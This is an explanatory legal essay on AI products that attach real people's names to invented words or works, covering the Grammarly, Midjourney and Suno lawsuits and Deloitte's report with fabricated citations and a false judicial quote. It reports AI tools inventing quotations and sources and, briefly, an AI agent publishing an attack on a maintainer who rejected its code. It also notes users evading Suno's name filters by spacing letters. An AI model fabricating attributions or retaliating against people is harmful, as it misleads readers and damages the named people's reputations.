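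Superhuman can build on this because advice about writing interests the public, and a style guide that uses Stephen King's novels as examples may name him and be sold at a profit. Superhuman could also cite C.B.C. v. Major League Baseball (2007), in which a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protected a company's right to sell fantasy-baseball games using hundreds of players' names and statistics without a licence.

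But the batting averages were true, and courts have been much less willing to protect invention. In Spahn v. Julian Messner (1967), New York's highest court upheld a judgment for the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn over a children's biography full of made-up dialogue. In Eastwood v. National Enquirer (1997), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld $150,000 for Clint Eastwood over an "exclusive interview" he had never given. The quotations were fairly harmless, but the impression that he had chosen to talk to a tabloid hurt him. Angwin similarly objects to appearing to take part.

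Because Eastwood was a public figure and the article was not an advertisement, he had to prove both that the interview was false and that the editors meant readers to believe it was real or were reckless about it. Dustin Hoffman sued a magazine that had altered a still from the film *Tootsie* so that he seemed to be wearing new designer clothes. In Hoffman v. Capital Cities/ABC (2001), the same appeals court threw out his award because he had not proved that the magazine intended to mislead its readers.

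Much therefore depends on whether Grammarly's comments count as commercial speech, which includes advertising and gets weaker protection. The comments are hard to classify. A note such as "Sharpen the opening" doesn't advertise anything, but it is what customers pay for, and a program writes it. If a court treated the comments like magazine articles, King and other public figures in the class would need evidence of what Superhuman's staff intended, which the design documents might provide. Mehrotra says that a product manager and a couple of engineers made the decision to launch.

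The disclaimers also help the company here. They do not defeat the claims under the publicity statutes, which do not require confusion. But if users understood that software had written the comments, Expert Review lacks the invention found in Spahn and Eastwood and looks more like a clumsy tribute than a fake interview. Angwin may therefore have to argue about confusion even though she chose claims that do not require her to prove it.

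### Asking a chatbot for the same thing

Mehrotra compared Expert Review to asking Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT which people would give the best feedback on a draft, then asking the chatbot to work from those people's writing. Newton acknowledged that a chatbot told to "edit this the way Casey Newton would" will also do so without his permission, and without even Grammarly's fine print. He still thought Expert Review was worse, but not by as much as he would like.

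The legal difference is probably larger than he suggests. Someone who types Newton's name into a chatbot knows that Newton isn't there and is asking for a guess. The chatbot's developer has not offered anyone advice in Newton's name, and the name does not help sell a subscription that covers every other subject as well. A court would have trouble finding that the developer knowingly used the name for trade. The request also clearly resembles a conversation about a writer's style, which free-speech law protects. With Grammarly, the user asked for a review and the company's software added Angwin's name.

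In the Getty case, Stability could not blame its users for watermarks they had not asked for. Patel suggested that Superhuman might try a similar defence by arguing that Angwin's name never came up until somebody went looking for it. Mehrotra replied that this was not the company's core argument. The defence would be awkward because the tool did not let users choose a reviewer, but if journalists testing the feature were the only people who saw her name, her damages would be small. Superhuman has logs of every interaction, though they are not sorted by expert, and Getty's experience suggests that Angwin's lawyers should insist on at least a sample.

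Some chatbot features fall in between. If a general assistant volunteers "Stephen King would cut this paragraph," it has chosen the name itself, as Grammarly's tool did, but this is one answer among millions and the developer isn't selling King as a feature. A developer that offers a menu of famous editors, or advertises notes from King, is doing what Superhuman did. If a chatbot answers the request for Newton's view with a sentence in quotation marks, the quotation is invented no matter who supplied the name, but the right of publicity will seldom apply because nobody used Newton's name to sell anything.

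## Imitations of named artists, authors and musicians: Andersen v. Stability AI and similar disputes

Asking an image generator for a dragon in the style of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, is much like asking a chatbot to edit like Casey Newton. The user supplies the name and knows that Rutkowski will not paint the dragon. Rutkowski may lose a commission because of the picture, but so far nobody has said anything false about him.

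Artists and musicians who sue AI companies usually object to every step in making an imitation and to its consequences, but the law treats each of these differently.

| What happens | Who does it | Claims that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns a creator's style | Developer | Copyright, for copying the training works; Illinois biometric law, if training captures a voiceprint |
| A product accepts the creator's name in a prompt | Developer or deployer | Right of publicity, largely untested |
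| A company uses the name to advertise the product | Developer or deployer | False endorsement and right of publicity; in England, passing off |
| Someone sells the result under the creator's name | Usually a user | Right of publicity, false endorsement, sometimes defamation; in England, section 84 and passing off |

Copyright protects particular works, not a manner of painting or singing, so an artist can sue over the copying of her pictures during training but not over the style the model learned from them. It is harder to sue because a product responds to a creator's name in prompts. False endorsement and passing off both require that somebody was misled or probably would be, and the user who typed the name can hardly be confused by it. A claim under publicity law is therefore more natural.

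### Midjourney's list of 4,700 artists

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists sued Stability AI, the image generator Midjourney and the online art community DeviantArt in San Francisco. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the case that October, including the right of publicity claims, because the complaint gave too few facts. The artists filed an amended complaint that added more plaintiffs and another defendant, Runway AI. It also replaced the publicity claims with two Lanham Act claims against Midjourney alone. Julia Angwin's lawyers later made the opposite choice, bringing publicity claims rather than Lanham Act claims.

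The new claims rested on a post by Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, on Discord, the chat service where people used Midjourney. He linked to a spreadsheet of about 4,700 artists and called it "our style list". Andersen, Rutkowski, Karla Ortiz, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye were on it. They alleged that Holz had promoted the list as a guide to what the software could imitate, and that Midjourney's "showcase", a gallery of pictures made by users, displayed their names with some of the pictures.

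Orrick let both claims continue on 12 August 2024, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024). Midjourney had argued that the false endorsement claim identified nothing false, because the artists did not deny that the software could recognise their styles, and a list of styles does not imply that anyone on it approves of the product. It also pointed to messages in which Holz said that the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering" (a fantasy card game), arguing that anyone who read them would have known that Midjourney had not signed the artists up.

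Orrick refused to consider the messages, because the artists disputed what they meant and he had to take the complaint's facts as true. He added that even if the list was not enough, the artists had also relied on the showcase. He left for summary judgment the question of whether a reasonable consumer would think the artists endorsed Midjourney.

He treated Smith v. Chanel (1968) the same way. In that case, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a seller may truthfully call its perfume a copy of a famous one. The seller had openly presented its product as an equivalent, and nobody had alleged confusion about sponsorship. Evidence may yet show that Midjourney's list was truthful comparative advertising of the same kind.

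Midjourney's last defence was the First Amendment. In Rogers v. Grimaldi, the federal appeals court in New York held that using a name in an expressive work is lawful if the name is artistically relevant to the work and does not explicitly mislead people about the work's source or content. Orrick found that the artists had plausibly alleged that the names misled people. He also thought it an open question whether promoting software that other people use to make art is expression.

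The list by itself is weak evidence of endorsement, because few people would suppose that 4,700 artists had all agreed to promote one product, and a list compiled from Wikipedia probably includes many who are dead. A right of publicity claim, which does not depend on confusion, would have suited the list better. The showcase may give the artists a stronger claim, but much depends on how the names appeared there. A name displayed like a credit might suggest that the artist took part, whereas a name in the text of a user's prompt shows what the user asked for.

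### Can an artist's style be trade dress?

The second claim concerns trade dress, the overall look of a product or its packaging when buyers identify the maker by that look. The shape of a Coca-Cola bottle is the standard example. The five artists argued that their pictures have such a look, that Midjourney's users copy it, and that Midjourney is responsible because it controls and profits from the copying.

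The artists had to describe the look they wanted to protect. They described Andersen's work as simple, cartoony and often strictly black and white, with a recurring young woman who has big eyes and a striped shirt. They described Brom's as gritty, dark fantasy images in traditional media, and Kaye's as three-panel comics inked with a thin pen. Midjourney objected that these descriptions were too vague to protect and that protecting them would give each artist a monopoly over ordinary techniques.

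Orrick partly agreed. He accepted that some of the elements were vague and possibly too broad on their own, and that nobody owns "simple, cartoony drawings". But he considered them together with the allegations about CLIP and about Midjourney's use of the artists' names in the list and the showcase. CLIP is a component trained on captioned pictures that steers the generator towards images matching the prompt, and the artists called it a trade dress database. On control, he relied on the allegations that Midjourney had built in CLIP and marketed artists' names as a feature.

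The precedents mostly favour Midjourney. Orrick quoted the leading trademark treatise, according to which courts "have almost uniformly said no" when asked whether an artist's style can be a trademark. Geddes cites an exception, Romm Art Creations v. Simcha (1992), in which a federal court in New York stopped a company from distributing posters that resembled the work of the Israeli painter Itzchak Tarkay. Orrick thought the usual cases did not readily fit a product that imitates an artist's style when someone types the artist's name, and he wanted a full record before deciding.

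Without the names, the trade dress claim would be little more than a claim to own a style, and it would probably fail. A developer that trained a model on the same styles but never published a list of names would be much harder to sue on this ground.

### Three years without a trial

Matthew Butterick, one of the artists' lawyers, wrote in *The end of the beginning* that the ruling "only means we get to start". A later discovery ruling separated the claims about names from the much larger copyright dispute. In *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the content of Midjourney's training data was irrelevant to false endorsement and that a trade dress comparison needs only the pictures the software produces. The artists must therefore prove these claims from what the public saw.

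The trial has been delayed repeatedly. JIPEL, a New York University law journal, gave the date as 8 September 2026. By January 2026 it had moved to 5 April 2027, according to the parties' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026). The artists then won two extensions of about three months each, the second over Stability's opposition. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the judge will hear arguments on both issues on 29 September 2027, and no trial date is now set. He wrote that he did not expect to grant any further delays.

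At that hearing, the artists will ask to represent everyone on the list whose name users put into prompts. Midjourney and the other defendants say that questions specific to each artist will outweigh the shared ones. That objection is a serious one for false endorsement, since how well the public recognizes the 4,700 names must vary widely.

### The musicians' case against Suno

Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, sells software that turns a short prompt into a finished song. Record companies sued it over copyright. On 31 August 2026, four musicians sued it over identity rights: the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell, David Lowery of Camper Van Beethoven, the blues musician Guy Forsyth and the saxophonist Eduardo Calle. They argue that many performers have sold the rights in their recordings but still own the rights in their names and identities.

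The musicians' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) describes what Suno produced when someone entered only a musician's name. "Guy Forsyth" produced a blues-rock song titled "Guy Forsyth" with a picture of a smoky room. "Ed Calle" produced two Latin jazz songs, illustrated with a saxophone in the shadow of palm trees. "Buddy Guy" produced a slow Chicago blues whose singer, the musicians say, resembles Guy in timbre and phrasing. They call the name a "retrieval key" that Suno built into its product and allege that the company encourages paid marketing partners to advertise this ability.

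The plaintiffs add that none of their claims depends on showing that a song reproduces a particular recording. They also disclaim ownership of any genre or style, in a passage quoted by Music Business Worldwide. Both statements help reduce the risk that copyright law will displace their claims.

Bland (2026), in *Jason Isbell Sues Suno Alleging AI System Is Using Musicians' Identities*, counts 17 claims. Most are right-of-publicity claims under the laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico, including California's common law, the Illinois Right of Publicity Act and the New York Civil Rights Law. The musicians also rely on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get written consent before it collects a person's voiceprint. That claim could succeed even if nobody typed a musician's name, because the violation is collecting the voiceprint without consent. Suno will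 probably dispute that training a music model extracts anything that would identify a singer.

On 3 November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment* (Klein, 2026) reports that its lawyers compared a prompt to a producer in a studio asking for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", which they say is protected speech. They also said that Suno does not pass names to the model but translates them into descriptive tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". They argued that Congress chose not to protect artistic style and that the musicians want state law to protect it anyway.

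The musicians call Suno's filters faulty and say that users can get round them by typing spaces between the letters, as in "t a y l o r s w i f t". But most of their examples are consistent with Suno's account. A program could look up Forsyth and pass the words "blues-rock, male vocals" to the music model, which would then produce roughly the song they describe without any information about him. The Buddy Guy example is different, since no tag of that kind would reproduce one man's voice. A listener who knows the prompt may hear what he expects, so the musicians would need a blind test with comparison songs made from the tags alone.

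The producer analogy works for musical style but much less well for voices. When Ford's agency told a singer to sound like Bette Midler for a commercial, the instruction was a kind of speech, and Ford still lost. The analogy also doesn't cover advertising. Klein reports that Suno had earlier withdrawn an advertisement featuring the singer Mary J. Blige after learning that she had not authorised it. If the musicians can prove that Suno's paid partners promoted the product with artists' names, they will have a conventional right-of-publicity claim, regardless of how the software responds to prompts.

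On 24 November, sixteen more plaintiffs joined, including The Chicks and the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore. Suno had objected that the original four plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live, or on behalf of dead artists. The new plaintiffs answer much of that objection and avoid the problem Angwin faces as a New Yorker suing on behalf of people everywhere.

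The amended complaint also covers Suno's newest model, v6, which the company says it built using only licensed music. The musicians reply that a record label can license a recording but not the performer's identity. They allege that "Willie Colón" still produces trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Judge Angel Kelley's order of 25 November denying Suno's motion to dismiss appears to be procedural, because she denied it in light of the new complaint, which replaced the one Suno had attacked. Suno can make the same arguments again, although Houghton (2026), in *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*, presents the order as keeping the case alive.

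Elvis Presley's estate sued Suno in California on 6 November, bringing both copyright and name and likeness claims, according to Henderson (2026), *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*.

### Books sold under Jane Friedman's name

Friedman's complaint to Amazon was legally simpler than Isbell's or Andersen's because it concerned a name on a product for sale. A reader had alerted her to the fake books. Amazon's tool for reporting intellectual property violations required proof of a copyright or trade mark, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin. She had no copyright in the books because she had not written them, and she had not registered her name as a trade mark. The tool suited publishers whose books someone had copied, but it did not cover authors falsely named on books they had not written.

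Amazon removed the books after her story spread on social media and in the press, although her legal position had not changed. Lewis Silkin notes the concern that less well-known authors might not succeed with similar complaints. Registering a name as a trademark in advance is only a partial solution, because it costs money and the US trademark office will not register an author's name that identifies the writer of only a single book.

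In England she would not have needed to own anything, because section 84 would have given her a claim against whoever published the books. Lewis Silkin think a platform could be liable too, especially if it ignored her complaint, but add that this may be unfair because platforms struggle to spot such books unaided.

She might also have sued for passing off if she had enough British readers to show goodwill. Defamation is less promising because a claimant must now show serious harm to her reputation, which would be difficult if hardly anyone bought the fakes. In 1913, before that requirement existed, an author won in both passing off and defamation against a magazine that had printed a story by a grocer's assistant under the author's name. The judge told the jury to find the story defamatory if readers would think the author "a mere commonplace scribbler".

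Geddes gives an example of the same wrong in visual art. In 2023 the New York illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 images in his style for sale under his name on a marketplace for NFTs, which are digital tokens that record ownership of an item such as a picture. Geddes thinks Dastar leaves creators in this position without a remedy, but Hanuka may have a better claim than she allows. Selling pictures under his name without his consent looks like the kind of trade that sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law forbid. He would have to find the sellers and show that the use took place in New York. These are ordinary enforcement problems, though neither is easy to solve on an anonymous online market.

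### Why leave style free?

Geddes wants Congress to strengthen the law against false naming but does not want to ban imitation. She argues that people imitate a style to pay tribute to an artist, to make new work from it, or to show they belong to a creative community. The lawsuits support her argument. The artists describe Ortiz's style partly by its sources, including American Renaissance painting. Isbell's complaint describes how the session players of Muscle Shoals, Alabama, shaped him as a teenager, so a right in style strong enough to stop Suno could also have been used against him.

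A legal right over an artistic style would be hard to define, as the descriptions in Andersen show, and companies would probably end up owning many of these rights. When ChatGPT users posted large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli in March 2025, many people sympathised with the studio. But a studio that owned its house style could also sue an animator who left and kept drawing the way she had learned there.

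The best argument on the other side is about scale. Geddes accepts that artists used to manage without much legal protection because few people had the skill to copy them convincingly, and that AI has removed most of that barrier. The US Copyright Office, in a 2025 report she quotes, warned that outputs in a similar style can dilute the market for the works a model was trained on, even if the outputs copy none of them. A ban on false naming would not help an illustrator whose clients switch to cheap, honestly labelled imitations. Geddes also leaves open whether some imitation should be unlawful in itself, such as the use of sacred Indigenous motifs.

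Her main example shows both the appeal and the limits of her position. The South Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi, famous for drawing detailed scenes from memory in front of an audience, died on 3 October 2022. Three days later, a French developer known as 5you released a model trained on his work and asked users to credit 5you. Fans were furious, and some sent death threats.

Geddes sees two harms. People may take the model's pictures for Gi's own, and people who have never heard of him may think the style began with 5you. Clear labels would deal with the first harm. She rejects a general duty to credit every influence as a remedy for the second, and would instead make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they trained on. These disclosures would inform researchers and other artists, but few people looking at a picture online would check them.

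She also argues that US law would give Gi no remedy if 5you sold the pictures as undiscovered works by him. English law would treat that sale differently from the model itself. Section 84 protects a person for 20 years after death, so until October 2042 Gi's estate could probably act against anyone who publicly exhibited such pictures in Britain under his name, but it could not use the section to stop people from making them.

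## Invented quotations and sources in published reports: Deloitte Australia

False attribution can be deliberate, as when someone sells a machine-made picture as an undiscovered Kim Jung Gi, but a deployer can also credit people with work they never did by publishing AI output without checking it. The best-documented example is a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government in 2025.

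The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000. The department published Deloitte's 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, on its website.

### The false references and the invented judgment

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, became suspicious when he saw a book in the report credited to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of public and constitutional law there. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025) quotes him as saying that either an AI had made it up or it was "the world's best kept secret".

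On 22 August a journalist sent DEWR a list of errors, which the department later released among other emails. Deloitte had cited two books by Crawford that do not exist, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article credited to Carolyn Adams in a law journal did not appear to exist either. Terry Carney had published an article in the journal issue Deloitte cited, but under a different title. Deloitte used his article to support a point about modular software design, but he had argued against attaching excessive conditions to welfare. According to Malay Mail (2025), Deloitte also credited a professor at Lund University in Sweden with reports that do not exist.

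Rudge then found an invented quotation from the judge in Amato v Commonwealth, a leading case on "robodebt", the scheme under which the government had claimed welfare debts from people by averaging their income. Deloitte quoted "Justice Davis" as saying that entitlements "cannot lawfully be reduced based on an assumption unsupported by evidence". The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) explains that Justice Jennifer Davies, whose name Deloitte had misspelled, wrote no such thing. She had made consent orders, which record terms the parties have agreed. Deloitte cited paragraphs 25 and 26, which the orders do not contain, and in three places its case reference led to an unrelated migration dispute. Rudge thought the invented quotation was worse than the invented academic works, because Deloitte had misstated the law in advice to the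 government.

Deloitte explained the cause in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance has released. At the end of the project, its staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house assistant running on OpenAI's models, to shorten an existing summary of the Amato case and to complete the draft citations and put them into the required style, using a full list of sources. The staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

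The model therefore had material to work from in both jobs and probably filled the gaps with plausible titles and paragraph numbers. Searching Davies's orders for the two quoted sentences would have revealed the problem within minutes.

### Corrections and a partial refund

Deloitte first insisted that the articles it cited were accurate and that only a few titles did not match. It supplied new references, including three book chapters by Crawford. Janina Boughey, who co-wrote two of them, told the Financial Review that the chapters did not support one of the citations and might support two others only in a general way. If Deloitte could replace the sources without changing any conclusion, the originals probably played little part in its reasoning.

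The department had approved AI only for analysing computer code. On 8 September it complained that nobody had told it AI had caused the errors, and demanded the return of the final A$97,587.11 instalment. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that Deloitte had told the Finance Department the opposite and withdrew that statement four days later.

The department published a corrected report on 3 October. Deloitte had removed the invented quotation and, according to a newspaper report copied in the AI Incident Database, a dozen references to the two imaginary works by Crawford. It had also added a note about using an OpenAI model, but the note described the approved analysis of code and left out the tools that had produced the errors.

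The department confirmed that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract, according to CFO Dive. By December the partner responsible was leaving the firm, and officials were still considering whether Deloitte had broken the government's code of conduct for suppliers, which could mean further repayments, according to the newspaper's account reproduced in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). On 3 February 2026 the department replaced the report again to correct more errors, according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

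In a letter of 14 October, Deloitte (2025) apologised to the department's secretary, the department and the government, but did not mention the academics or the judge. Pivot to AI's *Deloitte Australia writes government report with AI* (2025) quotes Crawford as saying, "It is concerning to see research attributed to me in this way." There are no reports that she or anyone else named in the footnotes received money or went to court.

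### Australia's right against false attribution protects someone else

Section 195AC of Australia's *Copyright Act 1968* (AustLII, 1968) gives a work's author the right not to have the work credited to somebody else. The right in section 84 of the UK Act has almost the same name, but it protects the person whose name is wrongly attached to a work. Crawford did not write the books, so the Australian right does not protect her.

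In 2005 the magazine Woman's Day printed a photograph of Princess Mary of Denmark in front of a portrait by Vladas Meskenas, but credited the portrait to another painter, Jiawei Shen. Meskenas sued and won in Meskenas v ACP Publishing (2006). The judgment, reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, records that his son telephoned the magazine about 90 times before it printed an apology. Bright Law's *How much is an artist's moral rights worth?* puts his damages at A$9,100. Shen was in Crawford's position, since the magazine had credited him with a portrait he did not paint, and the section gave him no claim.

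The Federal Court applied the same right in 2026 in McCallum v Projector Films. Mallesons report that a documentary's credits presented another man as its only principal director. The successful claimant was again the person who had lost the credit.

A claim over the invented quotation may also fail because the Australian right, created by amendments in 2000, covers only works in which copyright subsists, according to WIPO's copy of the amendments. Australian courts look for a human author, and in Telstra v Phone Directories (2010) they refused copyright in telephone directories that computers had largely compiled. If ChatGPT composed the words credited to Davies, they may have no author, in which case nobody could hold the right. Even if the words had an eligible author, the claim would have to involve an act the statute lists. According to AustLII, a defendant can infringe by putting a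 false name on a work without knowing it is false, but infringes by communicating the work to the public only if they know the name is false. The English standard of "reason to believe" is easier to meet.

Carney may have a better argument than the others because his article exists. Australian authors also have a right of integrity, which protects them against anything done in relation to a work that harms their honour or reputation. He could argue that Deloitte infringed this right by citing his article for something that is not in it. But Deloitte did not change or reproduce the article, and Arts Law's *Moral rights* notes that reasonable conduct is a defence to infringing this right, though not to false attribution. If a court accepted his claim, many careless footnotes would also be infringements.

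### When the book does not exist

English law would give Crawford the right kind of claim, but the invented books would still be a problem. Section 84 generally requires a statement, in or on a work, that she is its author. Deloitte's report is a work, but no reader would think she wrote it. The footnote names her as the author of a different work that does not exist, so nobody can print it, sell it or post it online.

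Crawford could argue that the title is itself a work. One of the invented titles has 15 words, more than the 11-word extract that European judges have said copyright can protect. But the title only describes the book's supposed subject, and courts have usually refused to treat titles as literary works. Australia's Federal Court refused copyright in newspaper headlines for similar reasons in Fairfax v Reed (2010). A judge would also have to accept that the footnote credits her with writing the title and not just the book.

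The judge, who was credited with two invented sentences, would have a stronger claim in England than Crawford, who was credited with two invented books, because the report prints the invented words under the judge's name. Like the soil scientist's three sentences, those words might well count as a work. The department put them online, so it would be liable only once it had reason to believe that the attribution was false, as it did after the journalist wrote to it.

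Researchers in Canada have the same difficulty. Firstpost reported that a Deloitte report for a provincial government cited papers that the named researchers say they never published, and listed groups of co-authors who say they never worked together. Because nobody wrote those papers, the researchers cannot claim they were denied credit as authors. Fortune (2025) found no public information about a refund when the errors came to light that November.

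### Passing off and false testimonials

For decades Australian governments maintained that passing off and defamation law protected authors well enough. The government finally conceded that those laws were "fragmentary and incomplete" and created moral rights, as Wiseman (2005) describes in *Moral Rights in the Australian Academy*. The new rights belong to authors who lose credit, so people credited with work they did not do still depend on the older law. Wiseman also explains that academics had seldom needed legal protection because universities enforced their own attribution rules, with penalties up to dismissal. Those rules do not apply to consulting firms.

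Australian passing off law is fairly generous to plaintiffs who work in a different trade from the defendant. In Henderson v Radio Corporation (1960), two professional ballroom dancers stopped a record company from using their photograph on the cover of a dance record, because buyers would have thought they recommended it. Crawford could show that lawyers and officials know her name, but a footnote suggests only that she has published something relevant to the sentence, not that she recommends the report. Her name did not win Deloitte the work either, since the department had signed the contract six months before it received the footnotes.

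The Australian Consumer Law prohibits false testimonials, and a business that uses one has to produce evidence that it was not misleading. But a testimonial concerns the goods or services on offer, and none of the false references praised Deloitte. The prohibition would have applied if Deloitte had invented a professor's praise for its consulting work.

Section 18 of the same law is broader. It prohibits misleading conduct in trade or commerce, even if the business did not intend to mislead anyone, and the claimant does not need goodwill. Deloitte wrote the report for a fee, and its footnotes told readers that Crawford had written books she had not. She might well prove a breach. Anyone can ask for an injunction, but Deloitte had already removed the references. Damages require proof of loss caused by the conduct, and it is hard to see how she lost money, since the readers most likely to care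 about her work were also the most likely to notice the mistake. A claim against the department would also be difficult, because the law binds the Commonwealth only where it carries on a business.

Claimants in false-attribution cases have made these arguments. Mondaq reports that McCallum alleged misleading conduct alongside his moral rights claim, and Meskenas pleaded misleading conduct and passing off but dropped both at the hearing. The academics' best remaining claim might be defamation, if they could show that the false references damaged their reputations.

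### A film trailer, a news site and a court brief

Other deployers have published invented words under real names and faced different consequences. The company whose model produced the words is not reported to have paid anything in any of these cases.

| Case | Who bore the cost | What the misquoted people received |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's report, 2025 | Deloitte refunded A$97,587; the department still paid about A$342,000 | Corrections, but no reported payment |
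| *Megalopolis* trailer, 2024 | The distributor, Lionsgate, withdrew the trailer, and its marketing consultant lost the job | A public apology |
| Ars Technica article, 2026 | The site retracted the article, and press reports say it dismissed the reporter | An apology and a published retraction |
| Mata v. Avianca, 2023 | Two lawyers and their firm paid a $5,000 penalty to the court | Letters telling the judges what had happened |

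The trailer promoted Francis Ford Coppola's film *Megalopolis* by suggesting that critics had been wrong about his earlier work. It attributed dismissive quotations about films such as *The Godfather* to well-known reviewers, including Pauline Kael, who had admired *The Godfather*. Vulture, an entertainment site, could not find the quotations in the original reviews, and Lionsgate withdrew the trailer the same day. Press reports said that the consultant had found the quotations with an AI tool.

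The misquoted people had the strongest claims in this case. A trailer is advertising, so living critics could have relied on sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law. Film companies often quote reviews, and Lionsgate could have defended an accurate quotation as a fair account of what a critic had published, but it had no such defence for an invented one. However, several of the critics, including Kael and Roger Ebert, were dead. The living ones would have had to sue over a few words that were online for less than a day, and none is reported to have done so. Even Australia's ban on false testimonials would be awkward to apply, because the invented quotations insulted other films rather than praising this one.

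In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica wrote about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain widely used open-source software. He had blogged about an AI agent that published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The article quoted sentences he had never written or said. The reporter said he had used AI tools to try to extract quotations from the blog post and had ended up with paraphrases in quotation marks.

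Shambaugh would have had few legal grounds to sue. The right of publicity would not have helped him against a news article, and he was not selling anything under his name. In Australia, news publishers are largely exempt from the rule on misleading conduct. He got a retraction within days because the site's rules forbade invented quotations and its readers expected it to follow them. A client like Deloitte's has to insist on a correction, while newspapers need to make corrections to protect their reputations.

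In Mata v. Avianca, the deployers of an AI system had to answer to a judge. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, alleging that a serving cart had injured his knee, and his New York lawyers cited several decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One carried the names of real federal appeals judges. When the court asked to see the decisions, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had written. Judge Kevin Castel penalised them in June 2023, finding bad faith largely because they had stood by the cases after the airline and the court had questioned whether they existed. He dismissed Mata's claim the same day for a separate reason, that Mata had sued too late.

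Castel wrote that fake opinions can hurt several parties, including the judges and courts named as their authors, whose reputations might suffer. He ordered the lawyers to write to each of those judges, enclosing his ruling and the opinion falsely credited to that judge. He did not require an apology because he thought a compelled one would not be sincere.

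## False quotations as defamation: Masson v. New Yorker and Walters v. OpenAI

Defamation law covers the kind of reputational damage that worried Judge Castel in Mata v. Avianca. An invented quotation can do more damage than a hostile description, because readers take it as the speaker's own account of what she thinks. Defamation also requires neither goodwill nor fame, so it is the obvious claim for the soil scientist and for most other people whom a chatbot misquotes.

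A false quotation is defamatory only if it harms the person's reputation, and most of the bland editing advice that Grammarly put under Julia Angwin's name would not. The suggestion to invent a hospital patient is different, because anyone who believed it came from Angwin would doubt her honesty. Flattering misquotations are not defamatory. If a chatbot falsely quotes a scientist praising a rival's theory that she thinks is rubbish, her reputation may even improve, though in England section 84 might still give her a claim.

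Many US states, but not New York, fill part of this gap with a privacy claim called false light. It requires a falsehood that a reasonable person would find highly offensive, but no damage to reputation. In Cantrell v. Forest City Publishing (1974), a reporter described how a recent widow looked and behaved during his visit to her home, although she was not there. The Supreme Court upheld her damages award. But false light requires wide publicity, so an answer that only one user sees would not be enough.

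### Masson v. New Yorker: when altered words become false

Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, was projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives until the Archives fired him for advancing his own theories against Freud's. The journalist Janet Malcolm taped more than 40 hours of interviews with him and wrote a long New Yorker article that relied on lengthy passages in quotation marks. Masson sued for libel, saying she had made up some of the quotations.

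As a public figure, Masson had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He argued that a writer who knowingly changes a speaker's words, beyond correcting the grammar, has published a knowing falsehood. The U.S. Supreme Court majority in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991) thought that test too strict, since journalists working from notes often have to reconstruct what people said. It held that a deliberate alteration counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

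The majority also rejected the lower court's more lenient rule, which had allowed a writer to put any rational interpretation of a speaker's remarks inside quotation marks. Judge Alex Kozinski had dissented from that rule in the lower court's decision in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* He thought that quotation marks indicate the speaker's own words or something very close to them.

In one disputed passage, Masson described how two senior analysts, Kurt Eissler and Anna Freud, had treated him. Malcolm quoted him as saying that he was like an "intellectual gigolo", someone they enjoyed in private but would not take out in public. That phrase was not on the tapes, where the closest remark was that he was "much too junior within the hierarchy of analysis" for important analysts to be seen with. The justices thought a jury could find a material difference, because "intellectual gigolo"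 implies that he gave up his integrity for gain, not merely that he lacked rank. They found it immaterial that Malcolm quoted Masson as saying he adopted a new middle name because it "sounded better", when on tape he said he "just liked" it.

Five of the six disputed quotations could go to a jury, according to American Journalism Review's *The Press & the Law*, but Masson lost at a second trial. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* recounts that the jury found some of the quotations false and one of them defamatory, but decided that Malcolm had not written them with the recklessness that libel requires.

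The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether "intellectual gigolo" was defamatory under California law. It also held that the First Amendment does not require courts to subtract the harm done by the accurate parts of a publication from the harm done by the false quotation. An AI company could still argue for that subtraction under a particular state's law if, for example, its chatbot added one invented confession to a page of true but unflattering facts.

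Some of the errors researchers have counted would be excused under Masson. Perplexity's "drastic pay reductions" means much the same as the union leader's "savage pay cuts", and ChatGPT's version of Justin Trudeau's remark about tariffs kept its gist. When the person never spoke on the subject, there is no original to compare, but the majority's reasoning still helps because it describes how a fabricated quotation can injure someone. The quotation may have her say something untrue about herself, such as that she was convicted of a crime, or it may suggest an attitude or character she does not have.

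*Masson* is much less useful on fault. Malcolm wrote the article, so she would have known if she had invented a phrase, whereas usually nobody at an AI company knows that its model has invented one until someone complains.

### The embezzlement that ChatGPT invented

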